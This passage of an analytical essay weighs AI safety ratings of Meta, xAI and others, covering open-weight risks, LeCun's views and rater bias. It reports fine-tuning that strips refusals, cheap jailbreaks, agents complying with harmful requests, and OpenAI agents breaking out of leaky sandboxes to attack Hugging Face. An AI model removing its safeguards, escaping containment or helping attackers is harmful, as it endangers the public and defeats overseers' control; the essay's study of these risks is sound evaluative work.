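Closed models can have a similar weakness if the developer lets customers train them. Qi and colleagues (2023) used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service to break the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. Unlike a developer that has released its weights, however, OpenAI can withdraw this access. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI is winding down its fine-tuning platform and no longer admits new users.

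Control is only worth something if the company uses it, as xAI's slow response to the abuse of Grok's image editor showed.

### What open weights offer

Anyone can test an open model without permission. The release of Muse Spark Open makes it much easier to run a test like FAR.AI's on a Meta model, because Meta cannot block the testers' accounts or change the model partway through. Researchers can also look inside the model, retrain it and repeat one another's experiments exactly, which a developer's paid service rarely allows. The results wouldn't fully apply to the Meta AI assistant, because the open version has different safety training and none of the assistant's filters.

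A hospital or law firm can run an open model on its own computers and keep its records private. Open models also give customers an alternative when a developer raises its prices or withdraws a product.

Open-weight releases are already affecting competition. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert estimates that without Muse Spark Open and one other new American model, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would be better than the best Western one. He thinks the October releases roughly halved the gap between the best American and Chinese open models.

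Meta, however, keeps some control over how the model is used through its licence. Users must accept a list of permitted uses and display "Built with Muse" on their products, and companies with revenue above $20 million a month need a separate agreement. The terms also apply to what the model produces. These conditions restrain businesses much more than criminals, so they reduce the benefits of openness but do little to reduce its worst risks.

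Some of the benefits don't require open weights. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger et al., 2023) argues that for some very capable models the risks of release may outweigh the benefits, and that developers could pursue many of the same aims in other ways, such as giving selected researchers deeper access. But those researchers would depend on the developer's goodwill, which would make it harder for them to criticise the developer.

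### The marginal-risk argument

A model that can explain how to make a poison sounds dangerous, but so does a chemistry library. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argue that the right question is how much risk a release adds to what already exists. They propose six steps for answering it:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and how.
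2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models, for instance from web searches and closed models.
3. Consider the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models increase the risk despite those defences.
5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against the added risk.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

When they applied these steps to published studies of misuse, they found that most had skipped some steps and so could not establish how much risk open models add. In their own analysis, they judged the added risk from automated discovery of software flaws to be low at the time, partly because defenders can use the same tools. For sexual images of real people, they thought open models had added considerable risk and that good defences were hard to find.

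Muse Spark Open is a good example. Meta's Muse Spark report includes a scenario in which a small group with limited skill wants help with chemical or biological procedures.

The group could already use other open models. According to Lambert, Muse Spark Open performs somewhat better overall than Z.ai's GLM 5.2 but worse than GLM 5.3, released in August, and Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July. In Meta's tests from April, the original Muse Spark did only slightly better than the open-weight model Meta used for comparison, reaching the lower mark on 30 of the 44 attack-related tasks, compared with 29.

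Attackers can also use closed models, but how well that works depends on the developer. In FAR.AI's test, Grok 4.5 was far cheaper to jailbreak than the Claude and GPT models, though not for biology. Attackers who use a closed service also risk detection, and the jailbreak may stop working when the developer fixes the flaw.

The existing defences are mostly physical. The group still has to obtain controlled materials and carry out difficult laboratory work, and the release doesn't change either requirement.

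The added risk looks small, because a difference of one task in 44 means very little. The main uncertainty is that Meta ran those tests on the first Muse Spark, and version 1.2 is probably more capable. Lambert also observes that Western open models get far more use than Chinese ones of similar size and performance. That could make the release matter more than one would expect from the test scores, but an attacker looking for the best tool has little reason to prefer an American one. The extra use probably increases the benefits more than the severe risks.

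### Replies to the argument

Small increases in danger can add up across releases. Suppose 20 developers in turn each release a model 5% more dangerous than the previous one. Each can truthfully say that it added little, yet the last model is about 2.7 times as dangerous as the starting point. One way to account for this is to compare each release with a fixed baseline, such as what people could do before general-purpose AI.

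Developers can also use one another as an excuse. If two companies have equally dangerous models and each expects the other to release its weights, each can claim that its own release adds no risk.

If Meta counts only the risks that Muse Spark Open adds to those of existing open models, it should count only the added benefits too. If an attacker gains little from the model because GLM 5.3 exists, most researchers and businesses gain little for the same reason. But the case for added benefits is stronger than the case for added risks here, because the model is American and some Western customers avoid Chinese models.

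An estimate of added risk applies to the day of release, but people will still be running the weights years later, with better tools and training methods. This is a strong reason to leave a margin for error, though the weights matter less as better models appear.

Meta can't easily make this argument under its own framework. The framework now measures risk against a world without general-purpose AI, so the existence of Kimi K3 should not lower the risk rating of Meta's model. Meta also relied on safeguards to approve the original Muse Spark, and several of them, such as monitoring for persistent misuse, do not exist for downloaded weights. Meta says Muse Spark Open met the framework's thresholds for release and has strong safeguards. In the announcement, Meta doesn't say whether it tried to remove the model's refusals through further training, which is the most important test here. The full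 evaluation report was not yet out at launch.

### Experiments on open models

OpenAI ran such a test before releasing gpt-oss-120b, an open model with 117 billion parameters, in August 2025. Its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes two attempts. In the first, the researchers trained the model on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. In the second, which focused on cyberattacks, they trained it to solve hacking exercises.

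Even then, the model did worse than OpenAI's o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" threshold in both areas. The model may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open models, but it did not substantially advance what open models could do. OpenAI cited these results as one reason for releasing it.

This is much better evidence than a refusal rate, because it assumes that an attacker will remove the refusals. But OpenAI's researchers could only try the methods they had in 2025, and a later team might get more capability out of the same weights. The reassuring comparison with o3 also depends on OpenAI having set its "High" threshold correctly.

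A different approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats from the training data and trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. When they tried to put the knowledge back, the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of biothreat-related text. That was more than ten times the resistance of earlier methods, which add protection after the main training. The researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities.

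The filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. This is a serious weakness in a modern agent. Muse Spark Open can take in a million tokens at once, so an attacker could give it many papers to work from. But the attacker would first have to find the right papers, which is part of the work an unfiltered model would have helped with.

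Filtering is promising for small language models, but it may not work equally well for every type or size of model. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) reports that further training could sometimes quickly restore the excluded knowledge in models trained on genetic sequences instead of ordinary text.

The newest test measures how open models behave when nobody has tampered with them. Arena, a company that ranks models by users' blind votes, published it on 3 December 2026. According to ifeng's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report, Arena selected 735 dangerous requests from 180,000 real conversations. The requests involved cyberattacks, scams and invasions of privacy. Fifteen open-weight models each handled every request five times as agents in a sandbox without internet access, and other AI models judged whether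 they had helped.

| Model | Share of runs in which it complied |
|---|---|
| Inkling 2 Small (Thinking Machines) | 3.6% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 8.4% |
| Average of all 15 | About 15% |
| M3.1 Flash (MiniMax) | 44.2% |

The twelvefold gap between the best and worst models shows how much depends on the developer, even among open-weight models. Repeating a request also helped the attacker. On average, the models complied with 28.8% of requests at least once in five tries, and M3.1 Flash complied with 68.3%. If its five tries had been independent, its figure would have been about 95%, so it seems to refuse some requests consistently and accept others almost every time.

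The models complied with scam requests more often (18.9%) than with cyberattack requests (11.6%). They complied 26.9% of the time when they began by using a tool, compared with 2.1% when they began with text. In 29.5% of cases the model eventually refused but had already taken some action, so the refusal may have come too late.

Arena calls the test a preview. The test included no closed models, so the results can't show that open models are less safe than closed ones. It also didn't cover weapons or retrained models, and ifeng reports no result for a Meta model.

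The Future of Life Institute's benchmark results do allow a comparison between open and closed models. On AIR-Bench, which measures refusals, open-weight models had both the highest and lowest scores among the eight models with results. Z.ai's GLM 5.1 refused appropriately 94% of the time, and Mistral's Large 3 did so 40% of the time. Another benchmark uses hazardous virology questions that a model ought to refuse. GLM 5.1 failed to refuse 98.4% of them, and Google's closed Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to refuse 99.5%. Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3, both closed, did best, but each still failed to refuse more than 40%.

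An open model can thus behave as well as a closed one, or better, as long as nobody retrains it. This is the result that matters for ordinary users. But someone planning an attack will choose whichever version has no refusals, so OpenAI's worst-case test is the better guide to severe risks.

### What the Index counts

Only two of the Index's 37 indicators, both in the Current Harms domain, depend directly on whether a developer releases weights. Releasing them raises the score on one and lowers it on the other. The classification below is an interpretation of the Institute's definitions.

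| Effect of releasing weights | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Very hard to meet | Protecting Safeguards from Fine-tuning |
| Easier to meet | User Privacy, which counts whether people can run a model privately |
| Harder to meet in part | Watermarking, Military Use of AI, Major Safety Incidents & Response, Risk Treatment, Serious Incident Reporting |
| No direct effect | The other 30 |

The five indicators in the third row are harder because the developer loses control of the model. Someone who runs the weights can switch off a text watermark or ignore a ban on military use, and the developer may never hear about an incident. But the developer can still watermark the output of its own products, publish its rules, and respond well to incidents it learns about.

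An open developer could earn full marks on the other indicators, because it can still run human uplift trials, pay outsiders to find flaws, name the person who can stop a release, and protect whistleblowers. Meta's weak results on several of these have nothing to do with openness. On the fine-tuning indicator, the Institute makes an exception for weights with tamper-resistant safeguards, but it found no such safeguards in any of the open models it listed.

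Releasing open weights has only a small direct effect on a score. If a panellist weighted the nine Current Harms indicators equally, going from an A to an F on fine-tuning would take 0.44 off the domain score and 0.07 off the overall score, while Meta is 0.69 points behind Google DeepMind. A panellist who cares a great deal about open weights could penalise them more heavily, but there was little to penalise in July 2026, because the Institute recorded the weights of Meta's and xAI's flagship models as protected. Meta's Current Harms grade fell when its flagship changed from the open Llama 4 to the closed Muse Spark, mainly for reasons unrelated to weights.

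Openness alone is a poor reason to lower a grade. A developer manages the risk responsibly if it tests a version of its model retrained to be as dangerous as possible, publishes the results, and releases the weights only if those results are reassuring. It is fair to lower the grade of a developer that releases a highly capable model without showing what happens when someone removes its refusals, especially if the developer had rated an earlier version high risk before safeguards. Similarly, Kitson explains that the EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from some documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk.

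The next edition of the Index may not address the question. The Institute grades flagship models, and Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) presents the two closed Wonder models as the company's most capable. If the Institute grades one of them, it could again record Meta's weights as protected, even though anyone can now download Muse Spark Open.

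## Deciding whether leaders' views on catastrophic risk should count

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until November 2025, was one of the company's best-known advocates of open models and its best-known sceptic of the idea that AI could escape human control and destroy humanity. Elon Musk has warned of that danger since 2014. Yet xAI has a lower grade than Meta, which suggests that leaders' beliefs about the risk don't determine how carefully their companies work.

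### LeCun's argument

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on neural networks. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) describes him as the only one of the three who is not deeply concerned about AI's risks.

LeCun thinks that large language models, the technology behind Muse Spark and Grok, will never reach human-level intelligence, however large they become. In a January 2024 interview with TIME, he supported this by comparing how much data a model and a child take in. A model trained on nearly all the public text on the internet takes in about 2 × 10^13 bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about 20 million bytes a second, so the child has taken in more than 10^15 bytes, over 50 times as much. He concludes that most human knowledge comes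 from experience of the physical world and that text doesn't contain it.

He also argues that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate. That desire evolved in species that live in hierarchies, such as humans, but not in orangutans, which are clever and mostly solitary. People choose an AI system's goals and have no reason to build in a desire for power. If someone did, better AI systems would stop that system, much as the police stop criminals.

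Finally, LeCun expects AI to progress gradually enough for engineers to fix problems as they appear. In an earlier TIME interview, titled *Yann LeCun*, he compared AI to the jet airliner, which became very safe through decades of careful work.

Unlike current chatbots, LeCun's proposed system would learn a "world model", which predicts how the world will behave, and use it to plan a series of actions towards a goal. Engineers would build in guardrail objectives that the system's outputs could not violate. Training a language model to refuse only makes bad outputs less likely. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that LeCun left Meta to build world models at his own company, AMI.

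### Replies to LeCun

The calculation counts bytes, but most of what a child sees in one second is the same as in the second before. Children born blind also acquire common sense. A bigger problem is that the argument is about human-level intelligence, and a system can do great harm without it. Perrigo, who interviewed LeCun for TIME in 2024, points out that even stupid AI can be dangerous if people implement it poorly.

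In that interview LeCun said that language models only repeat what is already public and so do not help anyone make biological weapons. That claim now looks wrong, because Meta's own tests led it to rate Muse Spark high risk before safeguards. iNews24's *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"* (2026) reports that LeCun later made an exception for mathematics and software development, in Seoul in October. The exception covers cyberattacks, one of the main severe risks, because they depend largely on software.

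The usual reply to the point about domination is that a system could seek power in pursuit of a harmless-sounding goal, because almost any goal is easier to reach if the system has more resources and nobody switches it off. LeCun's explanation of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents comes close to conceding this. He told Forlini that the agents did exactly what they had been asked to do and that their sandboxes were leaky, so they needed no urge to dominate to break into another company.

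Aviation is a less comforting comparison than LeCun suggests. TIME's editors added a note to the interview saying that thousands of passengers died during the trial and error that made flying safe. Engineers could learn from each crash because it destroyed only one aircraft. They might not get a second attempt after a global catastrophe.

A guardrail in LeCun's design can block a harmful action only if the world model predicts the harm and the engineers have defined that harm correctly. LeCun says that writing guardrails is somewhat like writing laws, but people often find loopholes in laws. His approach may still be safer than today's. In the earlier interview, however, he admitted that nobody yet had a good design for a superintelligent system, and companies are selling language models in the meantime.

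None of this proves that AI will escape human control, and LeCun may be right that extinction is very unlikely. But he also says that better design and oversight would have made the recent incidents "totally preventable", and his reassurance in Seoul depended on proper safety standards. A company that followed his advice would still need secure test environments, monitoring, and someone in charge of both.

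LeCun has commercial interests in the debate, as do the executives he criticises. He told TIME that working at Meta influenced his opinion to some extent, and his new company stands to gain if language models fall short of expectations.

### Zuckerberg and Wang

In its evidence on Meta, the Future of Life Institute names Zuckerberg and LeCun as the strongest opponents of existential-risk concerns among the major companies. But they differ on superintelligence, which Zuckerberg wants to build and LeCun thinks is impossible with current technology. In a 2024 podcast, Zuckerberg said he worried more about an untrustworthy government or company having very strong AI, and he accepted that biological weapons were a sensible concern. He called deception by AI systems a longer-term, theoretical risk and said Meta focused more on risks it could already see.

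Meta's February 2025 framework was closer to Zuckerberg's position than to LeCun's. It covered biological weapons and cyberattacks, which LeCun had dismissed as scenarios for a James Bond villain, and it left out loss of control. LeCun was still chief scientist at the time, so his scepticism didn't stop Meta from writing rules about risks he didn't take seriously.

Alexandr Wang, who became Meta's Chief AI Officer in the 2025 reorganisation, takes these dangers more seriously. Shortly before joining Meta, he co-wrote a paper calling superintelligence a matter of national security and warning that rogue actors could use it to make biological weapons. His public remarks since have been milder. He has made the commercial argument that people won't trust Meta with a personal AI unless it behaves responsibly.

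Under Wang, Meta added loss of control to its framework and began publishing long test reports. The framework also lists autonomous replication and the gradual loss of people's ability to oversee AI as emerging concerns, but it doesn't commit Meta to testing for them. Wang may deserve much of the credit, but California's SB 53 took effect in the same period and would have required Meta to publish a framework no matter who was in charge.

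Meta's research record shows no such clear improvement. The Institute counts papers relevant to extreme risks, and found five from Meta in 2024, one in 2025, and three in the first five months of 2026. Meta's highest annual count so far was in 2024, under LeCun.

### Testing belief against practice

Musk called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat" in 2014. He told US senators in 2023 that AI had some chance of killing everyone, put the chance of AI "going bad" at 10–20% in 2024, and repeated the warning to a jury in 2026. He also supported SB 1047, California's unsuccessful AI safety bill, which Meta and OpenAI opposed.

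xAI has done little that matches these warnings. The Institute found no strategy for existential safety, no plan for monitoring models used inside the company, no papers on extreme risks, and no programme to support outside safety researchers. xAI has taken no public position on SB 53, New York's RAISE Act or the EU AI Act. It did sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice.

The table compares what leaders say with the number of safety papers their companies published between 2023 and May 2026.

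| Company | Leaders' public position | Safety papers | Existential Safety grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chief executive puts the chance of catastrophe at about 25% | 46 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | Its chief executive warns often, Google's does not | 40 | D |
| OpenAI | Chief executive once warned of extinction, now more optimistic | 28 | D+ |
| Meta | Long dismissive, more concerned since 2025 | 9 | F |
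| xAI | Musk warns of extinction | 0 | F |
| Z.ai | Chief executive signed a call to prohibit superintelligence | 0 | F |
| Mistral | Chief executive calls such warnings "distraction tactics" | 0 | F |

Anthropic and Mistral fit the theory that leaders' belief in catastrophic risk drives safety practice, but xAI and Z.ai contradict it. Such belief might still be necessary for a good grade, since no company whose leaders dismiss the risk gets one. Seven companies are too few to establish that, though, and a count of papers favours companies with large research departments.

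Musk's beliefs do seem to have influenced which risks xAI writes about. Its framework covered loss of control from the first finished version in August 2025, eight months before Meta's did. But xAI's only numerical limit for that risk was the weak one on dishonesty, which it later removed. A company can name a risk with almost no effort, but monitoring for it takes staff and can delay a launch.

### Where the Index grades opinions

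The four indicators in the Index's Existential Safety domain cover a company's strategy, its monitoring of internal models, its own safety research, and its support for research elsewhere. None directly measures what leaders believe, but they are based on the assumptions that superintelligence may arrive soon and that controlling it is an urgent problem. The Institute wants companies to have detailed plans that are highly likely to solve that problem "very soon". Someone who agreed with LeCun would see little point in such a plan.

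Meta and xAI both got an F in that domain, though the reviewers credited Meta with starting to engage with the risks of advanced AI. They put xAI among the companies with little evidence of engagement or little credible strategy.

Opinions count more directly in the Information Sharing domain. One of its ten indicators, on extreme-risk transparency, covers whether leaders publicly recognise that AI could cause a catastrophe, and how often, specifically and prominently they say so. A leader who published a careful argument that the risk was low would do badly on much of this. The domain's grading scale has the same problem, because it associates a D with messaging that "downplays risks". A rater can only identify downplaying by assuming that the risk is higher than the speaker says.

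The reviewers used leaders' statements to credit Meta for its change of attitude and to fault xAI for not living up to Musk's words. The Institute removed LeCun's statement from Meta's evidence after he left, although it still mentions him. A company's record can therefore look better because a sceptic resigned, even if its testing of models has not changed.

Another indicator records whether a company has endorsed the October 2025 superintelligence statement, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) reports that the Future of Life Institute recruited public figures to sign the statement. The institute is therefore giving companies credit for supporting its own campaign, which invites suspicion. But the indicator barely separates the American companies,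 because none of their leaders have signed. A few employees at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have signed, but nobody at Meta or xAI has.

### Should beliefs count?

One argument for counting leaders' views is that safety work costs money and delays products, so a company that doubts a danger is unlikely to prepare for it. Meta's original framework and Mistral's lack of one both fit that pattern. Another is that developers see warning signs first, so governments and the public depend on them to speak up.

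The companies themselves make the disputed assumption about the future that critics fault in the Existential Safety domain. Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, told Kulp that many of them are pursuing superintelligence without a plan for managing it safely. Wang's division is called Meta Superintelligence Labs. If Meta tells investors and recruits that it can build superintelligence, it cannot excuse its lack of a plan by citing a former scientist who thought the technology would fail.

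However, this justifies grading Meta's plan, not its leaders' opinions. Experts disagree about how likely AI is to escape human control, so a rater who deducts marks for doubting that risk is taking a side. Any chief executive can also warn about extinction in an interview, and more will if it earns marks. The Institute itself concludes that what leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI say is an unreliable guide to what their companies do, which undermines the practice of grading their views.

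### A rule for separating opinion from preparation

A better approach is to ask whether the company would find out in time if its leaders were wrong, and whether it would then act. A company would lose no marks if its leaders doubted that AI can escape control, but it would lose marks for failing to run a test that could settle the matter, or for giving nobody the authority to respond to a bad result. A company whose leaders warned of extinction would gain nothing without the same test and authority. Public statements would count only if they committed the company to something, disclosed a fact, or supported or opposed a particular law.

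This could oblige companies to test for every danger that anyone imagines. A reasonable limit is to include a risk only if the company's stated goals, its models' test results or the law makes it relevant. Loss of control qualifies because SB 53 requires developers to report an incident if they lose control of a model and someone is hurt or killed, or if a model deceives its developer to get round controls in a way that raises catastrophic risk. A company has to look for such incidents whatever its leaders think of the risk.

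By this rule, Meta's 2025 framework deserved a low mark for leaving out loss of control, but LeCun's interviews should not have lowered the company's grade. The 2026 framework deserves more credit, because Meta tested Muse Spark for harmful behaviour and published an unflattering result. It should still lose marks for accepting such behaviour in up to half of trials. Meta also promises to assess the risks of using its models internally, but the Institute found no plan aimed specifically at misaligned ones. This looks closer to the Index's description of a D (vague or incomplete plans) than to an F (no credible strategy), though the small number of research papers from Meta counts against it.

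xAI gets no credit for Musk's warnings. His support for SB 1047 does count, since he backed a specific law that would have restricted his own company, but it does little to make up for xAI's silence on later laws. xAI tests its models for dishonesty and for skill at AI research, yet it publishes no result that would require it to stop and names nobody who would decide. An F for Existential Safety is therefore fair. It would be equally fair if Musk thought extinction was impossible.

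The rule might have put Meta ahead of xAI in Winter 2025, when the panel counted Musk's openness about extreme risks in xAI's favour. If that openness added about 0.4 points to xAI's Information Sharing score, it accounted for xAI's entire overall lead of 0.07 points.

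## Testing whether the raters are biased

Besides objecting that the raters grade leaders' opinions, critics say that the raters share one view of the danger, reward paperwork, and penalise developers that release open weights or build irreverent chatbots. A biased rater can still be right about xAI or Meta, but if bias explained most of their low scores, the scores would be weak evidence of how either company manages risk. The raters publish enough numbers for outsiders to test parts of the charge.

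### The case against the raters

When the Summer 2026 Index came out, Axios cautioned readers that the Future of Life Institute, which rates the companies, has long pushed for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its panelists share those worries. The Institute's 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the largest AI models drew 30,000 signatures, according to Time.

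The Institute's grading scale also reflects its politics. A company matches the description of an A in Information Sharing only if it advocates stronger safety standards, both publicly and to legislators. The scale associates "mixed or neutral positions on safety regulation" with a C. A company that published everything about its models but thought new AI laws were premature would not fit the description of an A or a B.

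Another complaint is that the raters' idea of good practice comes from the companies that score best. In July 2025 Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called xAI's failure to publish a safety report for Grok 4 "reckless" and a break from "industry best practices", Fortune (2025) reported. Anthropic helped to establish those practices, so a rating based on them partly measures how much a company resembles Anthropic. SaferAI can answer this complaint fairly well because it took its criteria from older industries. Stelling and colleagues didn't get the idea of an executive in charge of risk from Anthropic, though they gave Anthropic 75% for having one and the median company got zero. They gave Anthropic only 34% overall.

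The most detailed criticism that scorecards reward paperwork concerns a different scorecard, Stanford's 2023 transparency index, in which Meta came first. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group that releases open models, argued that the index really measured how well a company documents a commercial product. OpenAI's GPT-4 got half the available points for "Methods" and "Model Basics", although OpenAI had disclosed nothing significant about how it built the model. By EleutherAI's count, releasing the weights and the training data was worth only three points out of 100. The group called the index a mostly "pay-to-win game" because a company could hire people to write a document for every item on the list.

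The critics had a stake in the argument, because they had worked on BLOOM-Z, an open model that they thought deserved 85%, or belonged to institutions involved in it. Their main point still applies to the Future of Life Institute's Index, which also relies heavily on documents. But a scorecard that rewards spending on documentation is unfair mainly to universities and volunteers, whereas Meta and SpaceX can easily afford it.

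Mistral, the French developer that came last in the Summer 2026 Index, complained to Axios that the approach penalises open-source work. Its customers decide how to deploy its models and can add safety controls, which a test of the model alone would not measure. Mistral also said it was a risk for a handful of companies to decide "behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone else. The complaint about open-source work has some basis, because the Future of Life Institute advised Meta in the Winter 2025 edition to take "a more cautious stance toward releasing model weights".

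The complaint about irreverence applies mostly to xAI. Raters who dislike Grok's jokes, or Musk, might grade xAI's testing and governance more harshly than the same practices at another company. Psychologists call this the halo effect, in which an overall impression affects judgments about unrelated qualities.

A rater with different concerns has also put Grok last. The Anti-Defamation League, an American group that fights antisemitism, found Grok the worst of six leading models at detecting and countering antisemitic and extremist content, according to OECD's *ADL Finds xAI's Grok Chatbot Fails to Detect and Counters Antisemitism* (2026). That result doesn't depend on beliefs about superintelligence, but it does little to answer the complaint about irreverence. Someone who thinks the raters are too easily offended would probably say the same of the League.

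### The panel, the donors and Elon Musk

Seven people graded the companies for the Summer 2026 edition.

| Panellist | Position |
|---|---|
| Stuart Russell | Computer scientist at Berkeley, directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI |
| David Krueger | Machine-learning researcher in Montreal, initiated a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI |
| Sneha Revanur | President of Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for AI regulation |
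| Tegan Maharaj | Machine-learning researcher in Montreal, works on ecological risk and responsible AI |
| Sharon Li | Computer scientist at Wisconsin, works on reliable machine learning |
| Yi Zeng | Professor in Beijing, heads an institute for AI safety and governance |
| Robert Trager | Directs an AI governance programme at Oxford |

The panel is diverse in expertise and nationality but not in its views on risk. None of the seven is a prominent sceptic like LeCun. The Future of Life Institute says it chose panellists who had no conflicts of interest, but financial conflicts are easier to rule out than conflicts arising from a panellist's convictions. Revanur's organisation, Encode, co-sponsored SB 1047, the California bill that Meta lobbied against, and Meta's lobbying is part of the evidence for its Information Sharing grade. The Institute doesn't disclose who graded which domain, so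 outsiders can't tell whether Revanur graded Information Sharing.

But the panellists criticise the leading companies too. One called Anthropic's plan for reducing the risks "entirely inadequate". Another dismissed interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings and a speciality of Anthropic's, because "detection is not prevention". If the panellists think the whole industry is reckless, that may explain why no company gets more than a C+, but not why Google DeepMind gets a C and xAI an F.

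The Institute's largest known gift came in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, who gave it digital coins then worth about $665 million. Musk, an early supporter, gave the Institute $10 million for AI safety research in 2015, served as an outside adviser, and signed its pause letter in 2023, the year he founded xAI. If Musk's ties had any effect, they might lead the Institute to favour xAI, and the 2025 panel did give the company credit for his warnings.

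The Institute's more awkward tie is to Anthropic, which ranks first. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Institute, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Tallinn doesn't grade anyone, but the Institute's staff choose the indicators and collect the evidence. This is a good reason to check Anthropic's first place against other ratings. SaferAI and AI Lab Watch also put Anthropic first, although the three ratings share some material. The tie has little bearing on why Meta and xAI trail Google, because Tallinn's investment in Anthropic gives the Institute no obvious reason to favor Google.

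### Removing the most disputed domains

Critics object most to two of the Index's six domains. Existential Safety assumes that superintelligence may arrive soon, and Current Harms includes topics that panellists may have strong feelings about, such as sexual images and military contracts. If these domains cause the low scores, Meta and xAI should catch up when the two domains are removed.

The Institute published only letter grades for each domain in Summer 2026, so the calculation has to convert them back to numbers. xAI's four remaining grades are D-, D, F and D, which convert to 0.7, 1.0, 0 and 1.0. Their average is about 0.7.

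| Company | Risk Assessment | Safety Frameworks | Governance & Accountability | Information Sharing | Average of letters | Possible true average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | C+ (2.3) | C (2.0) | C- (1.7) | B- (2.7) | 2.18 | 2.18–2.27 |
| Meta | D+ (1.3) | C- (1.7) | D+ (1.3) | D+ (1.3) | 1.40 | 1.55–1.78 |
| xAI | D- (0.7) | D (1.0) | F (0) | D (1.0) | 0.68 | 0.68–0.98 |
| Alibaba Cloud | F (0) | D- (0.7) | D- (0.7) | D (1.0) | 0.60 | 0.62–0.89 |
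| Z.ai | F (0) | D- (0.7) | F (0) | D (1.0) | 0.43 | 0.64–0.90 |

By this calculation xAI climbs from seventh to fifth, but it remains far behind Meta, and Meta remains well behind Google DeepMind.

The published letter grades appear to be rounded down, so an F can mean any score from 0 to just under 0.7. xAI's six letter grades average only 0.45, although its published overall score is 0.65.

The last column shows the possible range for each true average, calculated from the overall scores. Z.ai's overall score is 0.88, so its six domain scores add up to about 5.3. Its C- in Current Harms and F in Existential Safety contribute at most 2.7. The other four domains must therefore add up to at least about 2.6, an average of at least 0.64, so the 0.43 calculated from the letter grades is too low. The ranges for xAI, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai overlap, and xAI could be anywhere from fifth to seventh.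 But whatever the exact scores are, Meta leads xAI by more than half a point and trails Google DeepMind by at least 0.4.

Choosing other domains gives the same order. Google DeepMind has a higher grade than Meta in all six domains, so no reweighting could put Meta ahead. Meta has a higher grade than xAI in five, and both have an F in Existential Safety. xAI could overtake Meta only if nearly all the weight went to Existential Safety, the domain critics would most like to remove.

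Three of the ten Information Sharing indicators concern a company's opinions and politics. They cover what its leaders say about extreme risk, its positions on safety laws, and whether it endorsed the superintelligence statement. If a panellist weighted all ten indicators equally, a company that went from an F to an A on all three would gain 1.2 points in that domain and 0.2 overall. Meta would rise to 1.52, still about half a point behind Google DeepMind. xAI would rise to 0.85 and remain in seventh place.

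The two companies also trail Google DeepMind in earlier editions when the disputed domains are left out. The December 2024 figures in the table below use the domain grades reproduced in Tom's Guide's *Meta gets an F in first AI safety scorecard*.

| Edition | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 1.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Summer 2025 | 1.75 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| Winter 2025 | 2.08 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
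| Summer 2026 | 2.18 | 1.40 | 0.68 |

In 2025 the choice of domains changed the size of xAI's lead over Meta, but not their order. In Winter 2025, for which exact scores are available, removing the two disputed domains increases the lead from 0.07 to 0.29. If those two domains are illegitimate, xAI was clearly ahead of Meta then and has been clearly behind it since July 2026.

So the disputed domains and their weights do not cause the low scores. A halo effect could still be lowering them, because the same panel graded the other four domains. Those four also depend mostly on documents, so removing the other two does not address the complaint about paperwork. The Institute could test for a halo effect by publishing the individual grades without names, or by asking a few sceptics of catastrophic risk to grade the same evidence.

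### Changes over time

xAI's scandals offer a rough test of whether panellists punish a company for being offensive. The panel for the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2025 edition finished grading in early July 2025, using evidence collected up to 24 June. It therefore knew nothing about Grok 4 or the posts in which Grok praised Hitler. If those posts had turned the panel against xAI, its overall score should have fallen sharply in the next edition. Instead it slipped from 1.23 to 1.17.

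The domain grades moved much more, but in opposite directions. Current Harms fell from D+ to F, while Risk Assessment rose from F to D after xAI published its test results. The panel was evidently willing to reward xAI for them even a few months after one of the worst chatbot incidents to date.

This is weaker evidence of fairness than it looks. The Winter 2025 edition had no indicator for safety incidents, so it was unclear where the antisemitic posts would count in the grading. The Institute had also dropped two tests of resistance to attack from Current Harms and added a set curated by the Center for AI Safety, so the fall to an F may be due as much to the new tests as to the posts.

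The fall in Summer 2026 looks more suspicious. By then the Index had an incident indicator, and the scandal over Grok's images had happened. But xAI already had only 0.57 in Current Harms, so falling to zero there would have lowered its overall score by less than 0.1. Its overall score fell by 0.52, and more than 0.4 of that came from domains that are not supposed to cover the images.

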